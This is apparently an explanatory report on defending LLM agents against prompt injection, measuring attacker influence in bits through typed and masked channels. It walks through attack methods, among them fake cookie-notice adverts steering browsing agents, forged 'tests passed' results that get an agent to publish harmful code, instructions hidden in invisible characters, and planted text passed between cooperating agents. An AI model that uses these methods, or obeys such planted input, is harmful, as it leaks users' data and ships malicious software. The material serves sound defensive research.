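Letting only numbers and fixed choices through to an agent that repairs failing builds would stop a contributor from planting a line telling it to install a package. The contributor could still cause a particular error in a particular file, and so influence which code the agent opens and what kind of fault it tries to fix.

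## How many bits of attacker influence survive masking and typing?

Several hundred bits can survive. In a large software project, a typed bug report can carry about 347 bits chosen by an attacker, and a hundred entries in a masked log can carry up to about 640. Either is enough to encode a short sentence. But there is no reason for a model to decode a file number as text, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether models do this unprompted. In practice, the attacker mostly gains the ability to choose among existing options.

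### From channel capacity to a count of values

In information theory, a channel is anything that takes an input X and produces an output Y. Here, X is whatever the attacker does, such as writing a bug report, and Y is what reaches the planner model. The uncertainty about Y, called its entropy, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of each output. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The information that Y carries about X is the part of this uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows X:

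I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Channel capacity is the largest value of I(X;Y) over all ways of choosing inputs. Security engineers use the maximum because an attacker will look for the inputs that work best.

For a deterministic system, capacity reduces to counting. The same input always gives the same output, so knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is zero. Capacity is then the largest possible H(Y), which occurs when all the reachable outputs are equally likely. An attacker who can reach N outputs can choose inputs that make each one come up with probability 1/N, so

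influence = log₂ N

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies this reasoning to the scripts an agent runs. A language model is a noisy channel because its output is partly random. Noise can only lower capacity, so log₂ N is still an upper limit when a model fills in the fields.

N is the number of values the attacker can produce in the field, which may be far smaller than the number the field can hold. *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) gives the example of a 32-bit output over which an attacker has one bit of influence. The attacker's input can produce only two of the roughly four billion values the output can hold.

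The shopping agent in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* limits attacker influence further by giving its planner only the median review score. A single score from 0 to 10 can carry 3.5 bits. Suppose four honest reviews score 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker writes the fifth. The median is 8 whatever the attacker's score is, so the attacker has zero bits of influence (log₂ 1). If the honest scores were 3, 5, 8 and 9, the attacker could set the median to 5, 6, 7 or 8, which is two bits.

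### Why a low count doesn't prove safety

Researchers first counted the bits flowing through programs in order to protect secrets. McCamant and Ernst (2007), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Network Flow Capacity*, measured how much a program's public output reveals about its secret input. They treated information like water in a network of pipes and calculated the most that could flow through, which gave answers such as "17 bits". They tried the method on five real programs and found a previously unknown bug that violated one program's security policy.

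The narrowest part of such a network limits everything after it. Similarly, under information theory's data-processing inequality, later processing can't add information about the original input. If a typed report lets 347 bits through, the planner can't learn more than 347 bits about the attacker's choices from it, however it analyses the report.

Newsome and colleagues adapted the measurement to show how much influence outsiders have on a program, instead of how much secret information leaks out. Security tools of the time tracked data from outsiders and raised an alarm when it affected which instruction a program would run next. Many of these alarms were false, because harmless input often has some legitimate effect on that choice. Measuring the amount of outside influence helped separate real attacks from false alarms.

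They also warned that a small set of values doesn't prove safety, since one of those values may be harmful. For example, one bit of influence over whether a door is locked is enough for an attacker to unlock it.

A high count doesn't prove an attack either. Even an honest bug report needs many bits, because it has to identify a few lines in a project that may have millions. A designer can use the count to compare two versions of a report, or to find the field that lets most of the influence through.

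### The bug-repair report in bits

The typed report that guides the bug-repair agent has two fields for the whole bug and several more for each suspicious region of code. The numbers of categories, scopes and roles come from the published design. The project size of 4,096 files, each 1,024 lines long, is an assumption chosen to give round numbers.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
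| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Fix scope | 3 | 1.6 |
| Role of a region | 8 | 3 |
| File containing the region | 4,096 (assumed) | 12 |
| First and last line of the region | 524,800 (assumed) | 19 |

The last row counts every pair of first and last lines in which the first doesn't come after the last, giving 1,024 × 1,025 ÷ 2 pairs. Each region therefore carries 3 + 12 + 19 = 34 bits, and a report with n regions carries 7.3 + 34n bits. The design limits lists to "some small upper bound". With an assumed limit of ten regions, the total is about 347 bits.

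At eight bits per character, that is 43 characters, the length of "Please restart the server before you begin." A pull-request body at GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters holds more than 500,000 bits, about 1,500 times as many.

The total assumes that the attacker fully controls the quarantined model and can make it return any values that fit the format. Planted text would often give the attacker less control, but full control is the right assumption for a design that expects the quarantined model to be compromised. The judge model also reads the attacker's text, and its choice among three repair plans adds another 1.6 bits.

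The code regions hold nearly all the capacity, so restricting them would reduce it most. Limiting the report to three regions would leave about 109 bits, or 13 full characters. If the report pointed to one of 32 functions in a file instead of a range of lines, each region would carry 20 bits instead of 34, and the total for ten regions would be 207 bits.

The order of the regions also carries information. Ten different regions can appear in 10! orders, about 3.6 million, which is 21.8 bits. Software could remove those bits by sorting the list before the planner reads it. Sorting loses useful information only if the order is meaningful, for example if the quarantined model puts the most likely culprit first.

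Most of these reductions in attacker influence also remove useful information, because legitimate reports use the same fields. A planner that receives only three regions may miss a fourth that needs a change.

### A masked log in bits

After masking, an attacker can still choose which types of event appear in a log. AIOpsShield has 84 templates for the social network, one for each kind of record that can contain an outsider's text. If an attacker can trigger any of the 84 at will, each entry carries log₂ 84 ≈ 6.4 bits. The hotel site's 12 templates give 3.6 bits per entry, and the online shop's 132 give 7.0.

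A hundred entries in an order the attacker chose could then carry at most about 640 bits, or 80 characters. The attacker would probably have fewer than 84 independent choices, because a single request often writes several entries at once, always in the same combination.

Some of those bits depend on the agent seeing the entries in order. If it sees only how many times each type of event occurred, the 640 bits fall to about 178. A single count, such as the number of failed logins, carries only 6.7 bits if it can take any of the 101 values from 0 to 100.

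Other features of the log add to the total:

- **Timing.** If the log shows times to the second, an attacker who sends one request a minute can choose the second, which adds log₂ 60 or 5.9 bits per entry. Rounding times to the minute would remove them.
- **Repeated labels.** Because the same username always gets the same label, an attacker can choose which of ten failed logins share one. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten entries into groups, so the pattern carries 16.8 bits.

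Background traffic reduces the attacker's capacity because other users' entries are mixed in with the attacker's. Suppose half of the entries the agent sees come from other users, at random positions and of random types. If the agent could tell which entries those were, capacity would fall by half, to 3.2 bits per entry. Otherwise it would fall to about 2.2 bits per entry, or about 220 bits per hundred entries.

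Real traffic may hide the attacker's entries less well than this simple model suggests. Most ordinary entries belong to a few common types, so a run of rare errors stands out. Some masked entries also keep the client's network address, which helps identify those from the attacker.

### How noisy these signals are

The best measurements of such signals concern secrets leaking out of an agent rather than influence getting in. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents a page with four references, exactly one of which matched the agent's private task. The page linked each reference to a different pattern of web requests, and an attacker who saw only the requests tried to work out which reference the agent had picked. A perfect signal would reveal two bits, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

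| Signal | Most it can carry | Correct readings | Bits left, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of k links the agent opens | log₂ k | 93.8% | 1.6 |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| How many requests arrive (k possible counts) | log₂ k | 73.5% | 0.7 |
| Order of m requests | log₂ m! | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| Amount of data requested (b sizes) | log₂ b | 62.4% | 0.4 |
| Delay before a request (b time slots) | log₂ b | 58.6% | 0.4 |

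The percentages cover only trials in which the signal appeared. Every signal appeared in at least 87% of trials except the amount of data, which appeared in 41.5%. The last column is calculated from those percentages, assuming that wrong readings were split evenly among the other three references.

Order has the highest theoretical capacity when there are many items, but it lost about 70% of its two bits in practice because agents reorder requests or send several at once. A direct choice from a list lost only about a fifth. If incoming signals behave similarly, fixed-choice fields are much more useful to an attacker than order or timing. Even less of the information in order and timing is likely to affect an agent reading a log, because it lacks the decoding software that the attacker used to read the signals in these tests.

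Noise has a simple formula for a yes/no value. Suppose an attacker's planted text asks a quarantined model to answer "yes" or "no", and the model obeys with probability p in either case. The capacity is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A binary value that matches the attacker's choice 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of influence. At 60% it carries 0.03 bits, and at 50% it carries none, because it then matches no more often than chance.

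These fractions can make the risk look smaller than it is. Capacity measures how fast someone can send a long message reliably, using repetition to correct errors. An attacker who needs only one "yes" still gets it nine times out of ten, so the 90% is the more useful number for a single decision.

### Repetition

Even a small capacity adds up over many turns. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), which is also about secrets leaking out, gives the limit: over T turns, a channel with a capacity of C bits per turn can carry at most T × C bits. A contributor who decides whether each build passes or fails controls one bit per build, so 50 builds can carry up to 50 bits, or about six characters. If the result matches the contributor's choice only 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 27 bits.

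The bits accumulate only if the agent can see earlier build results. An agent that reads the last 50 results to look for a pattern receives all 50 bits, while one that starts afresh for every build receives one bit each time and can't combine it with the others.

Detection can lower the limit by blocking the most revealing questions, since the same paper notes that some questions extract far more information than others. A project could get a similar effect by limiting how many builds a new contributor can start in a day, which reduces T instead of C.

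### When bits become an instruction

Suppose an attacker encodes a 43-character instruction in the ten regions of a bug report. The planner reads that file 2071 probably contains the bug, somewhere between lines 310 and 644, and then reads nine more entries like it. It will open those files, find nothing relevant and probably write a poor repair plan. Someone with the right decoding table could recover the instruction from the numbers, but the planner has no such table and no reason to look for one. In the published design, the planner doesn't see the number 2071, because software has already replaced it with the file's path.

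Capacity measures how many messages a receiver could tell apart. It gives each message the same weight, regardless of what the receiver will do with it. Bits can become an instruction in three main ways.

The receiver may already have a **codebook**, a mapping from signals to meanings. Language models have learned many such codes, including the standard one that turns numbers into letters, but something has to prompt them to apply one. An attacker can't easily do that, because explaining a code takes text. The explanation can't reach a planner that never receives the attacker's text, and if the planner does receive it, the attacker can write the order there without a code. A codebook is more of a worry when it comes from somewhere else, such as the agent's stored memory or a flaw planted during the model's training.

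**Text that the number points to.** A file number carries 12 bits, but the file may contain thousands of words. If the attacker has already placed a file in the project, those 12 bits are enough to show the planner the whole file. The count for the bug report excludes the file's contents because they arrive through a different channel. A full count has to include every text that the typed values can retrieve.

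An attacker can also exploit the consequence a designer has attached to a category. The 52 bug categories include "flawed test", and a planner that receives this category may reasonably change the test and leave the code alone. If the code is actually at fault, the category's ordinary meaning leads to the wrong repair without any hidden message. A company's list of standard responses to error codes carries the same risk, because a code of a few bits selects a whole written procedure.

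For the first of these, 347 bits are much more dangerous than six, but the difference may hardly matter for the other two, because a few bits are enough to select a file or a category.

### Do models decode numbers without being asked?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent will decode and obey a message encoded in ordinary numeric fields. The closest test, *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), asked five models trivia questions with a second instruction, such as "Reply VIOLET", hidden among the words in invisible characters. One encoding used two invisible characters as binary digits, so that 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters. The other replaced each letter with an invisible counterpart.

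Without tools or a hint about the encoding, the models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python code but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and encoding. With both the tool and the hint, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%. Claude Opus 4 followed the instruction every time it was in the letter encoding, while GPT-5.2 followed it in about 70% of cases in the binary encoding and almost never in the letter encoding.

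The hints were in the system prompt, which an outsider who controls only a document can't edit. The high rates therefore show that models can decode such messages, while the low rates are closer to what an outsider could expect. But 11% is not negligible, since it means that a model with a code tool sometimes investigated odd characters unprompted and then followed the instructions they encoded.

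Numeric fields are probably safer than invisible characters, because a plausible file number gives the model nothing odd to investigate. This is another reason to limit the range of every integer. A single unlimited integer could hold the same 347 bits as ten code regions, but it would be 105 digits long, and a model might well investigate a number that long.

The five models in that test are also old by now, and current ones are better at working with raw data. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) tested six models on changing small compiled programs by editing their bits. Models could do this, but success varied widely between them. A listing that translated the bits into readable instructions helped five of the six, but four still failed most of their runs with it.

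The prompt in that task told the models that the bits were a program, whereas a planner reading a bug report has been told that the numbers are locations. This protection depends on how the planner understands its task, so it is weaker than a limit enforced by software. Nobody has measured how well it works for an agent with a code tool and instructions to investigate anything suspicious.

### Influence without decoding

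Values chosen from a fixed set may also sway a model without carrying any message. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant material before a question with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. The material was a list of animals, a story with varying paraphrases, a story with varying typing errors, or a JSON record of request metadata. The JSON record had 12 fields, such as the region and the number of retries, with six possible values each. Choosing all 12 values takes 12 × log₂ 6, or about 31 bits, and every value looks like routine data.

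The method has three steps:

1. Fill the slots at random 12,000 times and record how strongly the model favours one answer each time.
2. Estimate a small score for each option in each slot, so that the scores add up to a prediction of the model's preference.
3. Choose the options whose scores all push towards the same answer.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler could make Qwen2.5-14B answer either 7 or 5 with 99.3% probability by changing only which ten animals appeared in a list. Paraphrasing a six-sentence story moved Qwen3-8B from a 94% chance of "no" on a moral question to a 99.93% chance of "yes". Across 16 models and all four kinds of material, a simple additive model typically explained about three quarters of the variation between prompts. Prompts tuned on one model often pushed other models the same way.

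This complicates typed designs, because an attacker who controls many harmless-looking fields might bias a decision without a codebook. But the answers to the questions were unusually easy to bias, because the prompt contained no evidence for either one. A repair agent has source code and failing tests as evidence, and these may outweigh the effect of a retry count. The attacker would also need thousands of trial runs on the same model or a similar one.

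A single number seems to have little influence. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, told Llama models that they loved a particular number, then asked for their favourite animal. Velmurugan also reversed the test, telling the models that they loved an animal and scoring the numbers. The two sets of results were only weakly related, with average correlations of 0.11 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. Two small Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive relationship. The larger effects in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's tests came from adding up many weak ones, so limiting the number of fields should help here as well.

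The attacker gains at most one bit of influence over a two-way answer, however many bits go into such a prompt. A designer can therefore limit the attacker's influence by restricting the model's output as well as its input. Metere proposes a checkpoint between the model and its tools that recognises only a declared list of capabilities, such as reading a file, and refuses everything else. With a list of D capabilities, each call has D + 1 possible outcomes, including refusal, so it carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. Ten capabilities give 3.5 bits per call, and eight calls give about 28. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for systems of several cooperating models, has a gate with a similar limit of log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

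Metere's formula counts only which capability each call uses. If the model also writes a file path, a web address or the text of an email, that part of the call can carry as many bits of attacker influence as any other free-text field.

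## What harm can a few bits do?

One bit can be enough to make an agent publish harmful software, if the agent releases a new version whenever it reads "tests passed". The harm depends on the action that the bit selects, so counting bits doesn't measure it. Researchers have used false answers to send web-browsing agents to an attacker's page, even though the attacker couldn't change the agents' plans. The strongest published defence limits what an agent may do on each path through its plan, but it can't verify the report that selected the path.

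### A forged "tests passed"

Suppose an agent tests each proposed change to a project and publishes the changes that pass. A contributor submits harmful code and edits the test script so that it always returns exit code zero, which means success. The agent reads "pass" and publishes the code, following its plan exactly without having read any text from the contributor.

On one view, this is an old problem of bad data. The status is false, and the agent draws the conclusion that any engineer would draw from it. An ordinary release script with no language model would make the same mistake, which is a good reason to take this view. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) puts such cases in a separate category, judgment manipulation, in which untrusted data distorts a decision although the agent never mistakes the data for a command.

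On the other view, the contributor has given an order. Anyone who knows the plan can use it as a codebook in which "pass" means "publish". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* partly supports this view. It counts an injection as successful if the injection corrupts a value that the plan uses, even if the agent makes no unplanned call. But the corruption it considers still starts with an instruction that a language model follows, whereas a forged exit code needs no such instruction.

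A forged status that triggers publication can do the same damage as a planted sentence that persuades the agent to publish, because both end in the same upload, made with the same credentials. An attacker can use a planted sentence to request anything the agent's tools allow, while a forged status can only select an action that someone has already attached to it. The two attacks also need different defences. An exit code contains nothing for a detector or a mask to remove, and the log accurately records that the script returned zero.

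### The small message criterion

Security researchers found a similar gap between capacity and harm when they studied covert channels, which are paths that leak information although nobody designed them to carry it. Engineers used to rate these channels mainly by capacity, but Moskowitz and Kang (1994) showed in *Covert Channels* why capacity alone is not enough.

Their example is a channel that carries one bit at a time without errors but keeps slowing down. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, and the capacity is

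C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows

Yet the channel delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks, so a long-run rate of zero does not protect against a short, valuable message.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer decides what message length, transmission time and accuracy the system will tolerate. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive information. The paper doesn't recommend particular values.

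The criterion was meant for leaked secrets, but the same three quantities also apply to incoming influence. For the forged release, the message is one bit long, takes one build to send, and always arrives intact. A limit of one bit per build would not prevent the attack, even though it sounds strict.

Another of their examples shows how adding noise can lower a channel's capacity while still leaving an attacker in full control of an outcome. A database holds copies of its records at several levels of secrecy, and an update goes through only if every higher-level user votes for it. A process with access to secrets can signal to a low-level user by voting yes or no. Random refusals by the other users hide the signal, but the process can still block any update by voting no. With 13 other users who each refuse 20% of the time, the channel carries only about 0.03 bits per attempt, but an honest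 update would need about 28 attempts on average.

A single "no" still blocks the update every time. This is of little use for leaking a secret, since the receiver can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from an ordinary one, but it lets someone who wants the update to fail block it at will. A contributor who can break a build has the same power, however many other failures are in the record.

### Choosing a harmful branch

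An attacker can exploit a plan's choices by changing what the agent observes, even if the planner wrote the whole plan before the agent read anything untrusted. Foerster and colleagues identified this attack, called branch steering, in their work on computer-operating agents.

Their main example uses cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. An agent has to deal with these before it can use many sites, so the planner includes a routine for them in nearly every browsing plan. An advertiser can exploit the routine as follows:

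1. The user asks the agent to find something on a website. The planner writes a program that includes the instruction "if a cookie notice is visible, find its accept button and click it".
2. The advertiser places an advert on the site that looks like a cookie notice.
3. The program asks the quarantined model whether a cookie notice is visible. The model sees the advert and answers yes.
4. The program takes the cookie branch and asks for the position of the button. The model returns a position inside the advert.
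5. The agent clicks there, and the browser opens the attacker's page.

The planner wrote every step the agent took, so control-flow integrity holds. The attacker needed one false yes/no answer and one false position.

Sites that carry adverts usually check where the adverts lead. Foerster and colleagues got around this with a second, harmless site that doesn't check its adverts. The first fake cookie notice leads to that site, and another one there leads to the attacker's page. This works if the plan expects at least two cookie notices, because the program looks for each one without checking which site the agent has reached.

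The attack worked every time the plan handled cookies in roughly the expected way. It failed when the plan searched only for real button elements, which a simple image advert can't contain. Restricting the search this way seems an easy precaution, but an advertiser who can write the advert's code can get around it by creating a real button.

Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less capable. On the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction, the restricted agent solved only 28% on its first attempt. The 57% mentioned earlier counts tasks solved within five attempts.

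How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the plan already contains:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the attacker's page | A search for a common item, such as a cookie notice | One |
| Make the task fail | Any search that the attacker can misdirect | One |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that makes the transfer or submits the form | At least two that agree |
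| Send private data out | A step that reads data and a later step that sends it | At least two |
| Perform an action absent from the plan | Not applicable | Impossible by this method |

A transfer would also require the user to be logged in at the right moment, and the attacker can't see whether they are. Serious harm is harder to cause than a wrong click, mainly because few plans include a serious action, although every plan does if the agent publishes software.

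### Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues published a defence against branch steering in October 2026. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, their system, COBRA, writes a branching plan and lists which websites and tools the agent may contact on each branch and which values it may send. Software then checks each outgoing web request or tool call against the current branch's list.

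COBRA checks requests because you can't tell from a click alone what it will do. Suppose a branch permits a purchase at the displayed price of $40. If altered page content leads the agent to click a button that would spend $80, COBRA blocks the request because the amount is wrong. The permissions expire when the agent leaves the branch.

To test COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks, ranging from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. They ran 74 attacks against each of two existing designs. Of these, 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent that chooses each step after looking at the screen, and 87.8% succeeded against the fixed-plan agent from Foerster and colleagues. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the protection that each attack was meant to test, 87.4% of the attacks succeeded,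 so the protections had been blocking most of them.

The result depends on detailed permissions. In a separate benchmark, 14 attacks tried to take an unauthorised action on a site the user had asked the agent to visit. In one, the user wanted to post a comment on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and the attacker tried to add a key that gives access to a project. All 14 attacks succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites. COBRA blocked all of them when it had an approved description of each site's operations. Few websites publish such descriptions, but a tool that drafts them automatically covered everything needed for 18 of 25 browsing tasks.

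A language model also writes the permissions, and it can make mistakes. Zingrillo and colleagues compared 30 sets of these permissions with ones they had written by hand. Twenty-eight behaved correctly, one blocked a legitimate action, and one allowed an unauthorised action.

COBRA completed 97% as many of the benchmark's harmless tasks as the earlier fixed-plan agent. But fixing the plan in advance had already lowered the earlier agent's completion rate, so the comparison with an unrestricted agent on 361 general computer tasks is more informative. With up to five attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% inside COBRA, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. COBRA with Sonnet 5 cost about 63 cents per task, including repeated attempts, compared with 29 cents for a single attempt by the ordinary agent.

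COBRA doesn't establish whether a branch's condition is true, as Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge. If a user authorises a release only if the tests pass, the release branch has permission to publish. A forged "pass" selects that branch, and the resulting request to publish matches the branch's permissions.

They propose that the planner ask the user before committing to a plan if it detects that authorisation depends on something only untrusted content can establish. In tests where the user had left out a security-critical value, such as a delivery address, the planner asked in 20 of 22 cases. In a follow-up with 11 tasks and no attack, the agent completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user instead told it to rely on the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. These tests concerned missing values, so they don't show that the planner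 would reliably notice a doubtful condition such as "if the tests pass".

An ambiguous status can also cause harm without an attacker. Some COBRA plans try a tool first and use the website if the tool fails. If the tool makes a payment but the confirmation is lost, the agent sees a timeout and may pay again through the website. Both payments satisfy the permissions because COBRA checks each request separately and doesn't count them. Zingrillo and colleagues describe this possibility but didn't test it.

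### When one agent calls another

Branch steering also remains possible in systems with several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction. The coordinator passes the summary to a messaging agent inside an ordinary sentence, such as "send this summary to Julie". The messaging agent's planner treats the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as a request from its user and also plans an email to the attacker.

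Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's planner can use by name but can't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

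In a separate test of ordinary work, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

The researchers acknowledge that untrusted data can still choose among the branches of the plan. For example, a coordinator might send one request to a specialist if a tool returns "pass" and a different request otherwise. They don't count this as a violation of control-flow integrity, because both requests were in the plan from the start. A stricter property, under which untrusted input could not affect the system's actions at all, would rule it out.

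That is correct by their definition, but it means the 0.0% doesn't measure how often branch steering would work. One bit may also do more harm in such a system, because a false status that makes the coordinator call a specialist sets off everything in that specialist's plan.

### Steering by false statistics

An attacker who can't control a single important report may still be able to shift an average. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries have failed and that a malicious one has succeeded. The agent then recommends the malicious library to other users. The paper proposes this scenario to illustrate a type of attack and doesn't test it.

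An attacker doesn't need many false reports. Suppose a good library has 950 successes in 1,000 reports, a rate of 95%. Adding 56 false failures brings the rate below 90%. If the agent always chooses the library with the highest rate, the attacker may not need any false failures, since a new library with only 20 reports, all false successes, scores 100%. Requiring a minimum number of reports means the attack takes more time and resources, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to send that many.

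Each report is only one bit and looks unremarkable by itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across reports, such as one customer or access key supplying 90% of a tool's failures. They also recommend comparing the events that users' software sent with those that reached the analysis, which would expose reports that someone changed or deleted on the way. Neither check would catch an attacker who sends false reports from many accounts that look independent.

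How an agent uses a success rate matters more than how accurate the rate is. An agent can safely use success rates to decide the order in which it considers libraries from an approved list, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether to install a library that nobody has reviewed.

### Ranking signals by their worst action

These cases support ranking each signal by the worst action it can select, regardless of how many bits it carries. Where that action is serious, the system should confirm the signal with an independent source, make the action reversible, or ask a person to approve it.

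In this example, the build-repair agent described earlier receives only typed values, works on a separate copy of the code, and can also publish a version when the tests pass. The capacities below are for the same assumed project size as before.

| Signal | Bits | Worst action it can select | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of lines in a file | 19 | Reading the wrong lines | None needed |
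| File number | 12 | Opening a file that contains planted instructions | Have the quarantined model read it |
| Number of failures in the last 50 builds | 5.7 | Returning to an old version with a known security hole | A person approves the version |
| Error code, from a list of eight | 3 | Installing a package, if one code means "package missing" | Install only from an approved list |
| Status: fail | 1, shared with "pass" | Starting an unnecessary repair | Limit the number of repairs |
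| Status: pass | 1, shared with "fail" | Publishing harmful code | Independent tests and a person's approval |

The field with the most bits needs the least protection. A designer also has to rank each value of a field separately. In the status field, a false "fail" wastes some computing time, but the effects of a false "pass" can reach every user. The ranking changes whenever someone gives the agent a new tool. For example, a false "fail" becomes more serious if the agent gains the power to block contributors whose builds fail.

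**Independent confirmation** works only if the attacker doesn't control both sources. Rerunning the tests on a second server would catch a fault in the first server, but not the contributor's edited test script, which returns zero on both. The second run should use tests that the contributor can't change, such as those already in the project. Even then, the contributor's code runs during the test and might interfere with the result, so this check is better evidence but not proof.

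Foerster and colleagues ran into the same problem with the fake cookie notice. They added a check that compares the screen shown to the model with the page's underlying code. For simple image adverts, the code includes the label "Advertisement", which the advertiser can't remove. For adverts that contain their own code, the advertiser's fake notice replaces that label, so the attacker controls both what the model sees and the code used to check it.

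They also tried a checking model from a different company, which was independent of the first model but looked at the same screen. The page-code check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used simple adverts, and the version with the additional model flagged 5 of 10 that used adverts with their own code. The page-code check raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the version with the additional model did so on 3. A separate attack, which altered an advert's pixels to mislead the first model, got past both versions.

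Reversible actions suit repairs because a person can discard a proposed change before it reaches the main code. They help less with releases, since withdrawing Cline's unauthorised package could not remove it from machines that had already installed it. A project can reduce the damage by releasing each version to a small group first and waiting before releasing it more widely.

**Human approval** has to cover the exact action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of Alice, who approves a reply her agent is about to send. If her approval permits whatever message comes next, a planted instruction can make the agent send her private data before the reply. That message uses up the approval, so the system blocks the reply she wanted. If the approval covers only the exact text she saw, the system blocks the private data unless it is identical to her reply.

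For a release, the reviewer should approve one specific version of the code, identified by a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. They also need evidence besides the test status, because if the approval screen shows only "tests passed", the forged bit misleads them as well as the agent. If the screen also showed that the contributor had edited the test script, the reviewer would have a reason to stop.

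## Can an attacker's influence be removed altogether?

A designer can remove an attacker's influence over an agent's action only by making the agent ignore every signal the attacker can change, or by stopping the attacker from changing those signals. An agent that repairs failing builds can't ignore the build result, so a contributor who can break the build keeps at least one bit of influence over what the agent does. Several teams have recently proved security theorems about agents, but all of the theorems are subject to this limit. Each one either requires the system to block actions that depend on untrusted data or leaves some kinds of influence out of its guarantee.

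### Lampson's confinement problem

Security researchers first met this difficulty when trying to stop programs from leaking secrets. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can give confidential data to someone else's program without the program passing that data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem.

One of Lampson's examples is a bill. The program's owner has to see the bill, so the program can hide data in the amount. A program that chooses only the cents can send one of 100 values, or 6.6 bits, with every bill. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

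The program also has less obvious routes. It can create a temporary file and let its owner check whether the file exists, or it can slow the whole computer down in a pattern that another program detects. Lampson pointed out that any slowdown, however small, can carry a message reliably if the sender uses a suitable code.

He proposed four rules for confining a program that keeps no memory between calls:

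1. **Total isolation.** The program calls no other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system.
2. **Transitivity.** The program may call others, but each of those must be either trusted or confined as well.
3. **Masking.** The customer determines everything the program puts into a channel that outsiders can observe, including the bill.
4. **Enforcement.** The operating system makes the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, for example by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk reads.

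To mask the bill, the customer calculates the price from the vendor's published rates and the vendor accepts or refuses the job, much as companies already buy goods with purchase orders. The vendor would have to decide before its program saw the data, since a later refusal could carry one bit of information. Lampson's masking differs from the masking of logs, which replaces an outsider's words with a placeholder.

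Lampson was fairly optimistic about these rules. He argued that a trustworthy operating system is possible, and he called enforcement "conceptually straightforward", though perhaps resource-intensive. His main doubt was about listing the channels. He thought their number was finite but didn't expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels, which would take fewer resources.

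Lampson argued that blocking the known channels might be feasible, and he offered limiting their capacity as a way to save money, not as a last resort. Later accounts can make him sound more pessimistic. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) writes that Lampson suspected confinement might be routinely impossible to guarantee in even moderately complicated systems. This is a fair conclusion about guarantees, since nobody can prove they have blocked every channel without a complete list.

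### Reversing the problem

Lampson wanted to stop secret data from affecting what outsiders see. An agent's designer has the reverse problem of stopping outsiders' data from affecting what the agent does. Much of the theory carries over with the directions swapped. For example, Costa and colleagues describe secrecy labels, which list who may read a document, and integrity labels, which list who may have written it. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text that combines them. If Ann and Bob wrote the first document and Bob and Carol wrote the second, all three may have influenced the combined text.

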